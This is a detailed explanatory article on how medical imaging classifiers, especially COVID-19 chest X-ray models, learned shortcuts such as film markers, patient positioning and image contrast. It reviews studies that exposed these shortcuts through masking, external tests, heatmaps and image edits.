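Wang and colleagues knew that a network might use the wrong evidence. They cropped the top 8% of every X-ray to remove lettering and audited the model with GSInquire, a heatmap method that trains a second network to probe the first. For several COVID-19 patients, the maps mainly highlighted areas in the lungs. They concluded that they could "validate" that COVID-Net was not relying on markings, imaging artefacts or anything outside the body. They also reported that the highlighted areas often matched signs radiologists look for, such as the hazy patches called ground-glass opacities. Even so, they called the model "by no means a production-ready solution".

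The conclusion about artefacts was too strong for the evidence. A few saliency maps cannot rule out that the network used markers in the other films. A difference in contrast between the sources would affect the lungs as well as the background, so a network that used it could produce the same maps.

Other papers made similar claims. *Artificial Neural Network-Based Deep Learning Model for COVID-19 Patient Detection*, a 2021 paper on a model with 95.49% accuracy, presents Grad-CAM as a way to "visualize the infected areas" of an X-ray. But a radiologist would need to judge whether the areas it highlights are infected.

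Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, reviewed 22 early systems, most with reported accuracies of about 90% or more. In all 22, the COVID-19 films came from a different mix of sources than the other classes, and only one system restricted the network to the lungs. Arias-Londoño and colleagues also doubted the common assumption that a heatmap provides a clinical interpretation. When they trained a variant of COVID-Net on a much larger collection, it scored an AUROC above 0.99 for every class, but example heatmaps highlighted the corners of the film and the area around the diaphragm.

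Teams that collected X-rays from their own patients got lower scores. Maguolo and Nanni cite a group in Lombardy that took both classes from its own data and reached an AUROC of 0.80. A Spanish group detected 97% of severe cases but only 66% of mild ones, and its network could not distinguish infected people without symptoms from uninfected people. Some infected people have normal-looking lungs on X-ray, so a near-perfect score on a realistic mix of patients should arouse suspicion.

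### Classifying films without the lungs

Maguolo and Nanni tested how much of this performance could come from the source of the film. They took images from Cohen's repository, the NIH archive, CheXpert and the children's set, and resized each one so that its shorter side was 360 pixels. Then they blacked out a central square 240, 270 or 300 pixels wide. The largest square left a border only 30 pixels wide along the longer edges, with little or no lung in it. They trained AlexNet, an old and fairly simple network, to classify each film by its source.

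Because the repository had so few films, they split it into 11 parts and trained the network 11 times, each time holding out one part for testing. As far as the records allowed, they kept all the films from one doctor in the same part, so that the network could not succeed by recognising a hospital from its training data. For the smallest square, they also evened out the contrast and trimmed the films to similar proportions, in case the network was using either. The table gives the AUROC for telling the COVID-19 repository from each of the other sources.

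| Blacked-out square | NIH | CheXpert | Children's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 270 pixels | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| 240 pixels, contrast and shape adjusted | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 |

All of these figures are far above chance. Maguolo and Nanni point out that they are a minimum, because the square also hid any clues to the source in the middle of the film. They recommend that anyone reporting results on the COVID-19 repository also report how well a network can recognise the source alone.

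Their second experiment tested a possible remedy. They trained the network to distinguish the COVID-19 films from those of two other sources, then tested it on held-out COVID-19 films and films from the third source, which it had never seen. They describe using the black square in both experiments, so a fair test should give an AUROC of about 0.5. The AUROC was 0.68 when the unseen source was the NIH archive, 0.62 when it was CheXpert, and 0.36 when it was the children's set. The result for the children's set was 0.42 when they split the COVID-19 films by patient instead of by doctor.

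The network tended to rate the children's films as more likely to be COVID-19 than the real COVID-19 films. Maguolo and Nanni attribute this to a difference between the sources: the repository's films came from all over the world and had no common look, while the films within each large archive shared one. The network therefore learned to recognise the archives it had trained on and to classify everything else as COVID-19. It labelled nearly every film in this experiment as COVID-19. A model like this would raise false alarms at a new hospital, whereas the marker rule in the earlier two-source example missed every patient.

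The black square covered more than the lungs in some films and less in others. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) used a separate network to trace the lungs instead. They had trained pneumonia classifiers and become suspicious because the heatmaps often highlighted areas without lung tissue.

Two series of tests compared the scores of models trained on different versions of 256 × 256 pixel images. The first started with only the lungs visible and widened the visible area in steps, by up to 140 pixels. The second started with the whole film and blacked out more and more of the lungs. If all the useful information is in the lungs, the extra background in the first series shouldn't help, and blacking out the lungs in the second should bring the AUROC down to 0.5.

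On PadChest, a collection from a hospital in Spain, the score rose steadily as background was added and was still almost 0.88 with no lungs in the image. The RSNA films showed the same pattern more weakly, with a score of 0.79 without lungs. On CheXpert, adding background made no difference, but the score without lungs was still about 0.74. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues concluded that the bias in CheXpert is present throughout the image, so the network can detect it from either the lungs or the background.

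These three collections contained ordinary pneumonia but no COVID-19, and the researchers tested each one separately, so mixing archives cannot be the whole explanation. A hospital may, for example, X-ray its sicker patients on a different machine, or a patient's age or build could be visible outside the lungs. When the researchers then combined 424 COVID-19 films from Cohen's repository with 4,878 negative films from CheXpert, removing the lungs had little effect on the score.

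The outline of the blacked-out area might itself have revealed the diagnosis, because pneumonia blurs the edges of the lungs and makes them harder to trace. The researchers therefore repeated the PadChest test with plain rectangles and found no significant difference.

### Keeping only the lungs

If the background of an X-ray contains shortcuts, lung segmentation can remove it. A program traces the lungs and sets every other pixel to black before the image is given to the classifier. This reliably removes lettering and markers outside the lungs.

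In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography* (2022), Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen tested whether this is enough. They compared a later version of COVIDx with a data set from BIMCV, the medical image bank of Spain's Valencia region. The BIMCV films came from 11 medical centres in the same few months, and each had a positive or negative PCR test from the same day. The researchers trained four standard networks on each data set, first with full films and then with lungs only. The table gives the range across the networks. Precision is the share of flagged films that are positive, and recall is the share of positive films that the network flags. Each test set had 300 positives and 300 negatives, so guessing would give a precision of 0.5.

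| Trained on | Tested on | Full films: precision, recall | Lungs only: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | COVIDx | 0.96–0.98, 0.77–0.87 | 0.95–0.98, 0.80–0.87 |
| COVIDx | BIMCV | 0.56–0.61, 0.44–0.55 | 0.61–0.63, 0.43–0.71 |
| BIMCV | BIMCV | 0.65–0.76, 0.59–0.71 | 0.65–0.69, 0.56–0.71 |
| BIMCV | COVIDx | 0.58–0.82, 0.57–0.72 | 0.66–0.82, 0.57–0.69 |

With everything outside the lungs masked, the COVIDx models performed almost as well on their own test films and still performed poorly on the Spanish ones, so the shortcut was still present inside the lungs.

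Another test showed how heavily the networks relied on the source of the images. Dhont and colleagues trained them on positives from COVIDx and negatives from BIMCV, then tested them with the sources swapped. Recall fell from 0.84–0.94 to 0.04–0.08. For networks trained instead on BIMCV positives and COVIDx negatives, precision and recall on the swapped test imply that they classified almost all of the 300 BIMCV negatives as positive.

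The networks' heatmaps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including places where lettering can appear, but Dhont and colleagues attributed the bias to overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, and not to text or symbols. The masking experiment shows only that the networks didn't need the text, because they did just as well without it. Networks trained on full films may still have used it. The lung area of the images also reflects other differences between the sources, such as the patients' age and how ill they were.

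### Contrast and sharpness

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for two global shortcuts, contrast and sharpness. Both depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the software that processes the image. They are hard to remove safely because lung disease also shows up as a change in contrast.

The researchers took 46,894 normal X-rays from a Boston hospital and split them randomly in half. They changed the contrast of one half and trained a network to tell the halves apart. They trained another network in the same way for sharpness. Because none of the X-rays showed disease, the networks could only learn the changes in contrast or sharpness.

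Before using the detectors, the researchers tested them on films from the Henry Ford hospitals in Michigan, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals and the same months. The detectors should find no difference between these two classes, and their AUROCs were 0.48 for contrast and 0.56 for sharpness. When the researchers added an artificial difference, both detectors separated the classes perfectly.

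On COVIDx, the contrast detector separated COVID-19 X-rays from the others with an AUROC of 0.81, and the sharpness detector did so with an AUROC of 0.84, although neither had been trained on X-rays labelled as COVID-19. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, including BIMCV, their AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

Zhang and colleagues trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford films. The COVIDx model scored 1.00 on its internal test and between 0.57 and 0.61 on the three other collections. The Henry Ford model scored 0.78 internally and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere. A developer who saw only the internal results would have chosen the COVIDx model, which performed worse on outside data.

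The detector results show that the shortcuts were available in COVIDx, but not how much of the classifier's failure they caused, since the two training sets differed in many other ways. Still, the detector results fit well with those of Dhont and colleagues, who equalised the grey levels of every film before training and found that the bias persisted. Equalising grey levels doesn't restore detail lost to blurring or compression, so the films could still have differed in sharpness.

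### Is lung segmentation a remedy?

Lung segmentation reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify the source of an X-ray, with and without the area outside the lungs. Removing that area lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, from 0.93 to 0.78. But the score was still 0.91 for X-rays from the RSNA set, which supplied most of the normal class.

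Segmenting the films also made the heatmaps look much better. Teixeira and colleagues distrusted hand-picked examples, so they combined the heatmaps for all the test images. The networks often focused on the upper corners of full films, where lettering usually appears, but mainly on the lungs in segmented films. Segmentation lowered the score for COVID-19 from 0.94 to 0.83, which the researchers regarded as more realistic.

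When everything outside the lungs is blacked out, a network is probably using the lungs, because there is hardly anywhere else to find a pattern. A heatmap centred on the lungs therefore adds little evidence. It mostly confirms that the segmentation worked, and it would look much the same if the network were using the sharpness of the lung image.

Teixeira and colleagues also trained on COVID-19 films from some sources and tested on COVID-19 films from others, and got an AUROC of 0.9. They took this as evidence that their model was identifying COVID-19 rather than the source. However, both training and testing used negatives from the RSNA set. A network that recognised RSNA films and labelled everything else COVID-19, as Maguolo and Nanni's network seems to have done with its archives, would also have scored well. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledged that the shared source left some bias.

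In *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*, Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) concluded that segmentation is necessary and that the resulting model is reliable. They trained four networks on 4,300 films from COVIDx. On full films, the best network reached 97.3% accuracy, but its heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs. On segmented films, their final model reached 94.9%, and the highlighted areas were in the lungs. They cite Maguolo and Nanni on the danger of features outside the lungs, but they tested only on COVIDx. Dhont and colleagues had found that masked models do well on COVIDx and then fail on other datasets.

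Segmentation is therefore a reasonable precaution against local shortcuts, but it cannot correct for taking the two classes from different places. The Henry Ford and BIMCV results suggest that collecting both classes from the same hospitals over the same period helps more, although the scores are much lower.

### What became of the models

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the models published or posted as preprints between January and early October 2020. The search covered X-rays and CT scans, which are more detailed, three-dimensional images. It found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant from their titles and abstracts. The reviewers read the full texts, excluded papers that documented their methods too poorly, and assessed the remaining 61 in detail.

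Even in this better-documented group, 54 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The most common problem was the choice of patients, which put 45 papers at high risk. Some used children as controls. Others relied on public collections that anyone could contribute to, so there was no way to be sure that the patients labelled positive really had COVID-19. Only 13 papers reported an external test. In one of those, the developers hadn't noticed that the external data set contained both of the data sets used for training.

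Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, and they kept that conclusion in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They reviewed papers and did not survey hospitals, so the review doesn't show whether any hospital used such a model anyway.

Dhont and colleagues' later results suggest what a hospital could have expected. When they adjusted their networks to find 90% of the COVID-19 patients, as a screening test might need to, precision on data from another source was between 0.51 and 0.58. Flagging every patient would have given 0.50, because half of the test films were positive.

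## How did an audit show what COVID-19 models relied on?

Networks can identify the source of an X-ray even when the lungs are blacked out, but that doesn't show which features a COVID-19 classifier uses when given the whole image. To investigate this, DeGrave and colleagues built typical classifiers, tested them on X-rays from outside sources, computed heatmaps, and then edited individual X-rays to see whether the output changed. They posted a preprint in 2020 and published the paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021.

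The researchers had to rebuild the classifiers because most research groups had published instructions rather than trained networks. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that one set of instructions can produce many different models because training is partly random. The team designed a representative network, varied it, and audited hundreds of models, so the results apply to a type of model and not directly to COVID-Net or any other named system. The Allen School, the University of Washington computer science school where the three worked, reported evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent".

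### The data and the drop in score

Dataset I used the common approach of combining images from separate sources: 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients from the NIH archive and 408 X-rays of 262 patients from Cohen's repository. Only 312 of the 408 showed COVID-19, so positives made up about 0.3% of the data, and all of them came from the repository.

Dataset II was meant to be a fairer case. Its 96,270 negative films came from PadChest, a collection from a single hospital in Valencia, and its 1,596 positive films came from BIMCV-COVID-19+, a collection from several hospitals in the same region. The same research team published both collections.

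The network was a DenseNet-121 that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. DeGrave and colleagues trained it further on the X-rays, with one output for COVID-19 and 14 for the findings labelled in the NIH archive. They left out films of patients lying down and kept all of a patient's films in the same part of the data, so that no patient appeared in both training and testing. Each data set served as the external test for networks trained on the other. The preprint gives these average AUROCs:

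| Trained on | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the performance, which is right if performance is measured from chance, an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76, so the margin above chance fell from 0.492 to 0.26, and 53% of it remained. For Dataset II, only 40% remained. Matching the region had not helped, probably because the two Spanish collections still came from different periods and a different mix of hospitals. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones.

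The internal AUROC of 0.992 is suspicious, but the external 0.76 isn't unusually low for this task. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a model that also scored 0.76 when trained and tested on patients from a single institution, and 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution.

### Other explanations for the drop

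A network with too much capacity might have picked up quirks that a simpler model would miss, so DeGrave and colleagues trained two simpler models, AlexNet and a logistic regression on 1,024 fixed image features. Depending on the model and the data set, these scored between 0.75 and 0.93 internally and between 0.49 and 0.70 externally, so simplicity didn't help at new hospitals. Dropping the 14 extra findings and training for COVID-19 alone didn't help either. Those networks scored 0.990 internally and 0.74 externally when trained on Dataset I, and 0.998 internally and 0.62 externally when trained on Dataset II.

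The gap between internal and external scores could also have arisen because "positive" meant different things in the two data sets. Many of the repository's films came from journal articles, which tend to show visible disease, while the BIMCV films were labelled positive because of a laboratory test, even if the lungs looked normal. A network could therefore have learned real signs of COVID-19 in one data set and still failed in the other. To test this, the researchers relabelled the BIMCV films so that a film counted as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs, or possible signs, of COVID-19. Networks trained on Dataset II then scored 0.973 internally and 0.74 externally. The gap was slightly smaller than before, but the change was within the normal variation between training runs.

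DeGrave and colleagues concluded by elimination that spurious correlations were the best remaining explanation for the loss of accuracy. This leaves some room for doubt, because a network that did use the lungs could also lose accuracy on films with unfamiliar contrast or compression. Direct evidence required examining which image features the networks used.

### What the heatmaps and translated images showed

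In one negative film, the heatmaps, computed with expected gradients, highlighted the lungs but also the laterality marker. In one positive film, the strongest areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs, and in another the only highlighted area was the diaphragm. Across many films, the maps often highlighted markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative sources, and arrows drawn on figures from journal articles. They also highlighted the image edges and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that these areas reflected how the patient was positioned and whether the film was AP or PA.

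A heatmap may fail to highlight the disease because it misrepresents what the model relies on, or because the model relies on something else. To find out which, the researchers took 100 films that the network had classified as negative and replaced the 10% of pixels with the strongest scores with the corresponding pixels from the average COVID-19 film. This changed the output more than replacing random pixels did, so the highlighted pixels were important to the network's output.

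The team then used a different technique to find out what distinguished the two classes in the first place. A CycleGAN is a pair of image-translating networks. Here, *G* turned negative films into films that looked positive, and *F* did the reverse. Each had an opponent, a discriminator, that learned to tell translated films from real ones. Training minimised

*L* = *L*(*G*) + *L*(*F*) + E|*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*| + E|*G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*|,

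where *x* is a negative film, *y* is a positive one, and E is an average over films. *L*(*G*) and *L*(*F*) are low when the translated films fool the discriminators. The last two terms are low when translating a film there and back returns the original, which discourages the networks from drawing an entirely different patient.

The CycleGAN made the lungs paler to add COVID-19 and darker to remove it, which is medically sensible. It also frequently added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders.

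The formula doesn't involve the classifier, so the translated films show how the two classes differ, whether or not a classifier uses those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran the translated films through their classifiers. Measured against the original labels, the AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 for Dataset II. The classifiers now mostly ranked films by the class that the CycleGAN had imitated, so the changes were enough to reverse their output. But the lungs, markers and borders all changed at once, so this test can't show how much each contributed.

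### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

The researchers edited films by hand to isolate single features. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film in which the heatmaps had highlighted them. The shoulders tended to sit at the top edge of positive films and slightly lower in negative ones, and the heatmaps highlighted them only in the positives. So the researchers copied a negative film's shoulder region into that film's top corners.

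They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the network's probability of COVID-19. A log odds of 0 means even odds, and adding *c* to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^*c*. The last column of the table follows from the p-values in the preprint.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Odds multiplied by about | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
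| Positive film gets the negative film's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 1/280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative film gets the positive film's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 1,000,000 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders copied to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 700 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Same shoulder edit on another film | −8.75 | −3.33 | 230 | 6 of 1,000 |

DeGrave and colleagues report changes in log odds of −5.63, +13.85, +6.57 and +5.42. (The two outputs printed for the first shoulder edit differ by 6.47, which would mean the odds changed by a factor of about 650.) The heatmap highlighted the shoulders only after the shoulder edit.

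The new marker raised the negative film's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost exactly one half. The positive film's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the network must have relied on other features to classify it as positive. At a cut-off of 0.5, none of the four edits would have changed the diagnosis. But because the training data contained so few positives, a hospital would probably choose a much lower cut-off, which the edited negative film could easily exceed.

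Pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a network, so the researchers needed a comparison. They repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size and calculated

p-value = (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of random patches and *r* is how many of them had a larger effect in the expected direction. If the marker were no different from any other patch, its effect would be equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The chance that at most *r* patches would beat it is then (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). For the positive film *r* was 0, so the p-value was 1/1,001, the smallest that 1,000 patches can give.

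The more obvious formula, *r*/*n*, would have given zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that it also produces too many false positives. With 1,000 random draws and a threshold of 0.001, a meaningless effect would count as significant about twice as often as it should.

Each of these small p-values is strong evidence about one place in one film, but very little evidence about other films. The researchers would need to edit more films to learn about others, even if they tested 100,000 patches instead of 1,000. They had also chosen films in which the heatmap highlighted the marker. When they swapped markers in two films where it didn't, the output moved by less than 0.1, with p-values of 0.251 and 0.900. This supports the heatmaps, but it also means that the network's reliance on markers varied from film to film. The edits prove that a marker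 can have a very large effect on this kind of network, but not how often it does.

Random patches are also a fairly weak baseline, because they seldom contain a sharp white letter. Exchanging markers between two negative films would have shown how much the output changes when the lettering changes but its style still indicates the same class. However, the positive film's marker raised the output and the negative film's marker lowered it, which partly answers this objection.

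Janizek told the Allen School that a system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, but problems become clear only over many images. Edits that expose a problem also need to be checked across many images. For a later audit of skin-lesion classifiers, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had dermatologists judge thousands of generated images.

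### Shortcuts that survive an external test

External tests reveal shortcuts that stop working at a new hospital, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts may keep working there. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex or a film's projection, and every average AUROC was at least 0.949, even on films from the other data set. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore detect these traits at almost any hospital.

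For a shortcut to raise the external score, though, its link with the label has to carry over as well. The preprint's summary of the four sources suggests which ones would:

| | NIH archive (negative) | COVID-19 repository (mostly positive) | PadChest (negative) | BIMCV-COVID-19+ (positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| AP films | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
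| Average age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

In both data sets, the share of women was 7.7 percentage points lower in the COVID-19 source than in the COVID-negative source. For a yes-or-no trait, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' shares, so a rule that scored men above women would get about 0.54 in either data set. That is only slightly better than chance, but the rule would work equally well in both data sets without using any evidence from the lungs.

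Relying on projection, by contrast, would have lowered the external score in this audit. In Dataset I, PA films were more common in the COVID-19 source, so a network could learn to treat PA as a sign of COVID-19. If each source is treated as one class, that rule alone would score about 0.57 in Dataset I but only 0.23 in Dataset II, where the COVID-19 source had far more AP films. The link with age also reverses. Projection could still make an external test misleading elsewhere, if the training and test hospitals both took AP films of their sicker patients.

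Positioning is the better example. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the films in each source, they saw similar differences in positioning between positives and negatives in both data sets. The shoulder edits had already shown that their network was sensitive to positioning, so some of its external score of 0.76 may come from the position of the shoulders.

The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That may well be true, but they didn't measure it. They attributed the half of the performance that disappeared to shortcuts, and part of the remainder to shortcuts that still worked. Nobody knows how large that part is, and some of the loss could have occurred because the network failed to recognise real signs in unfamiliar images.

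### Did explainable AI prove the case?

DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI, meaning heatmaps and other methods of finding out how a model reaches its output, should be required before such models are used in clinics. Their audit supports a slightly different conclusion. The external test showed that something was wrong, and the heatmaps suggested where to look, but the edits proved that the marker and the shoulders changed the output. Without the edits, a sceptic could have attributed the highlighted corners to the heatmap method rather than the model.

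The heatmaps were still useful for suggesting what to test. Earlier work on pneumonia had already implicated lettering, but most people would not think to test the height of a patient's shoulders. The researchers did so because the heatmaps highlighted the shoulders in positive films and not in negative ones. An external test could not have identified this cue, and a model that relied on it might even have scored better on such a test.

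This supports using heatmaps to generate hypotheses during an audit, but gives little support for showing a heatmap beside each patient's X-ray as a safeguard. Chapagai and colleagues found that heatmaps used that way added almost nothing beyond the model's own confidence. Several of the audit's heatmaps did highlight the lungs, and a doctor who saw only those could have been reassured.

Swapping patches between images also works only for features with a specific location. An audit that used only heatmaps and patch swaps could therefore have missed a network's reliance on sharpness or contrast, the global shortcuts that Zhang and colleagues detected in COVIDx.

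## Where else have medical imaging models learned shortcuts?

Researchers found shortcuts in medical imaging models before the pandemic and have kept finding them since. Some of these models were trained on a single hospital system's records, so the problem isn't limited to hastily combined datasets.

### When the hospital or scanner predicts the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the NIH archive and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 films from a hospital network in Indiana for an external test. The pneumonia label was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of films) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai films came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels there also included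 cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out films from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. It could raise its score on the combined test by ranking Mount Sinai films above NIH films, because about 91% of the films with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of those without it. A rule that used only the hospital scored 0.861 on that test. On films from Indiana, the network scored 0.815, while networks trained on one source scored 0.725 and 0.756. Combining the sources therefore didn't make the model worse, but the combined test greatly overstated how good it was.

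To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, and only the division of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
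| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis. The scores in Indiana fell, but only 39 films there showed pneumonia, so they are uncertain by about 0.09 in each direction.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. Using a version of the class activation map, they calculated how strongly each cell of a 7 × 7 grid pointed to the hospital. In 100 NIH films, an average of 36 of the 49 cells each identified the NIH with at least 95% certainty. (Each cell also draws on pixels outside it, so the clues may be less widespread than this suggests.)

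The researchers subtracted the average value from the heatmap of each film, which left only the strongest areas, including a metal token in the corner of the image. The heatmaps therefore showed a local shortcut, although most of the film indicated which hospital it came from. They were also made from the network that identified hospitals, so they don't prove that the pneumonia network used the token.

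Training and testing at one hospital would not have solved the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's films were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

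Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) examined Mount Sinai's records in more detail in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They had 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of them with a fracture, and information about each patient and how the hospital had handled the case. Their model detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. Other models used the same image features to identify the scanner, with an AUROC of 1.00. They also predicted whether the doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority, with an AUROC of 0.79. Hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89.

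The researchers then built a new test set that kept all 207 films with a fracture and paired each with a fracture-free film from a similar case. A model that detects the fracture itself should do about as well on these pairs as on random ones.

| What the paired films had in common | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random pairs) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including weight for height, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
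| Patient and hospital variables, including the scanner and department | 0.52 |

The model performed no better than chance when everything was matched. Matching only on age and sex, a common precaution, would have revealed almost none of the problem.

The model Badgeley and colleagues used was fairly crude, however. They took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output to ten numbers per film, and fitted a simple formula to those numbers. Ten numbers may not be enough to capture a thin fracture line. They ran the same kind of test on an Australian model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching, although there were fewer variables to match on. That model cropped the image to the hip joint and processed it at much higher resolution. It also had twice as many training films and a higher share of fractures. Networks can therefore learn to detect hip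 fractures, but an AUROC of 0.78 is not enough to show that a particular network has done so.

A shortcut based on patient data can mislead a doctor even when the prediction is correct. If a model raises its score because the patient is probably old and has probably fallen, a doctor who already knows both facts will count them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient data as if the two were independent. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that had learned from the images and patient data together. The difference was small here, but the doctor would have no way of seeing it.

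### Marks that doctors leave behind

Chest drains are a shortcut that an ordinary external test would probably miss, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat collapsed lungs. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied a DenseNet-121 that Zech had trained on the NIH archive to reproduce a well-known model. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain.

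The model's AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall. (If all three figures had used the same negative films, the overall figure would be about 0.91, so the sets of negative films probably differed slightly.) About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis and started treatment. The model was much less reliable for untreated patients, and an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

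The network was most likely detecting drains, because they are so easy to see, but the gap alone doesn't prove it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for films with drains, which could also raise the score. They found further support by using an algorithm that had no information about drains to group the films of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features. In the group with few errors, 84% of the films had a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many errors.

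The same work also tested the hip fracture model that had passed Badgeley and colleagues' matching test. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. A model can therefore avoid the known shortcuts and still do worse on the patients for whom a doctor would most want help.

Surgical ink allowed the cleanest experiment of these cases because researchers could add it to a patient's skin. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the images to remove the marks.

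| Image | Melanomas found | Moles wrongly flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The lesions were the same, so the ink must have caused most of the extra false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suggest that melanomas in the training data were marked with ink more often than moles were, which would make sense if doctors mark the lesions that worry them. The AUROC fell only slightly, presumably because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas and mostly preserved their ranking. Someone monitoring only the AUROC could therefore have missed a more than threefold rise in false alarms.

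Cropped images produced better results than uncropped images that had never been marked with ink, so something else around the lesion, or the lesion's size in the frame, probably affected the classifier too. Input gradient heatmaps also linked the ink to the false alarms, but the researchers had designed the study around ink, so the heatmaps confirmed what they already suspected.

### Traits that nobody can see in the image

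Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) deliberately chose an absurd task, training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of knee disease, and numbered more than 25,000 according to Food Manufacturing's *AI Thought Knee X-rays Show if You Drink Beer*. The networks did better than chance, which they should not have done if knees contain no information about diet. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language people use about AI, describes the accuracy for refried beans as moderate and the heatmaps as spurious.

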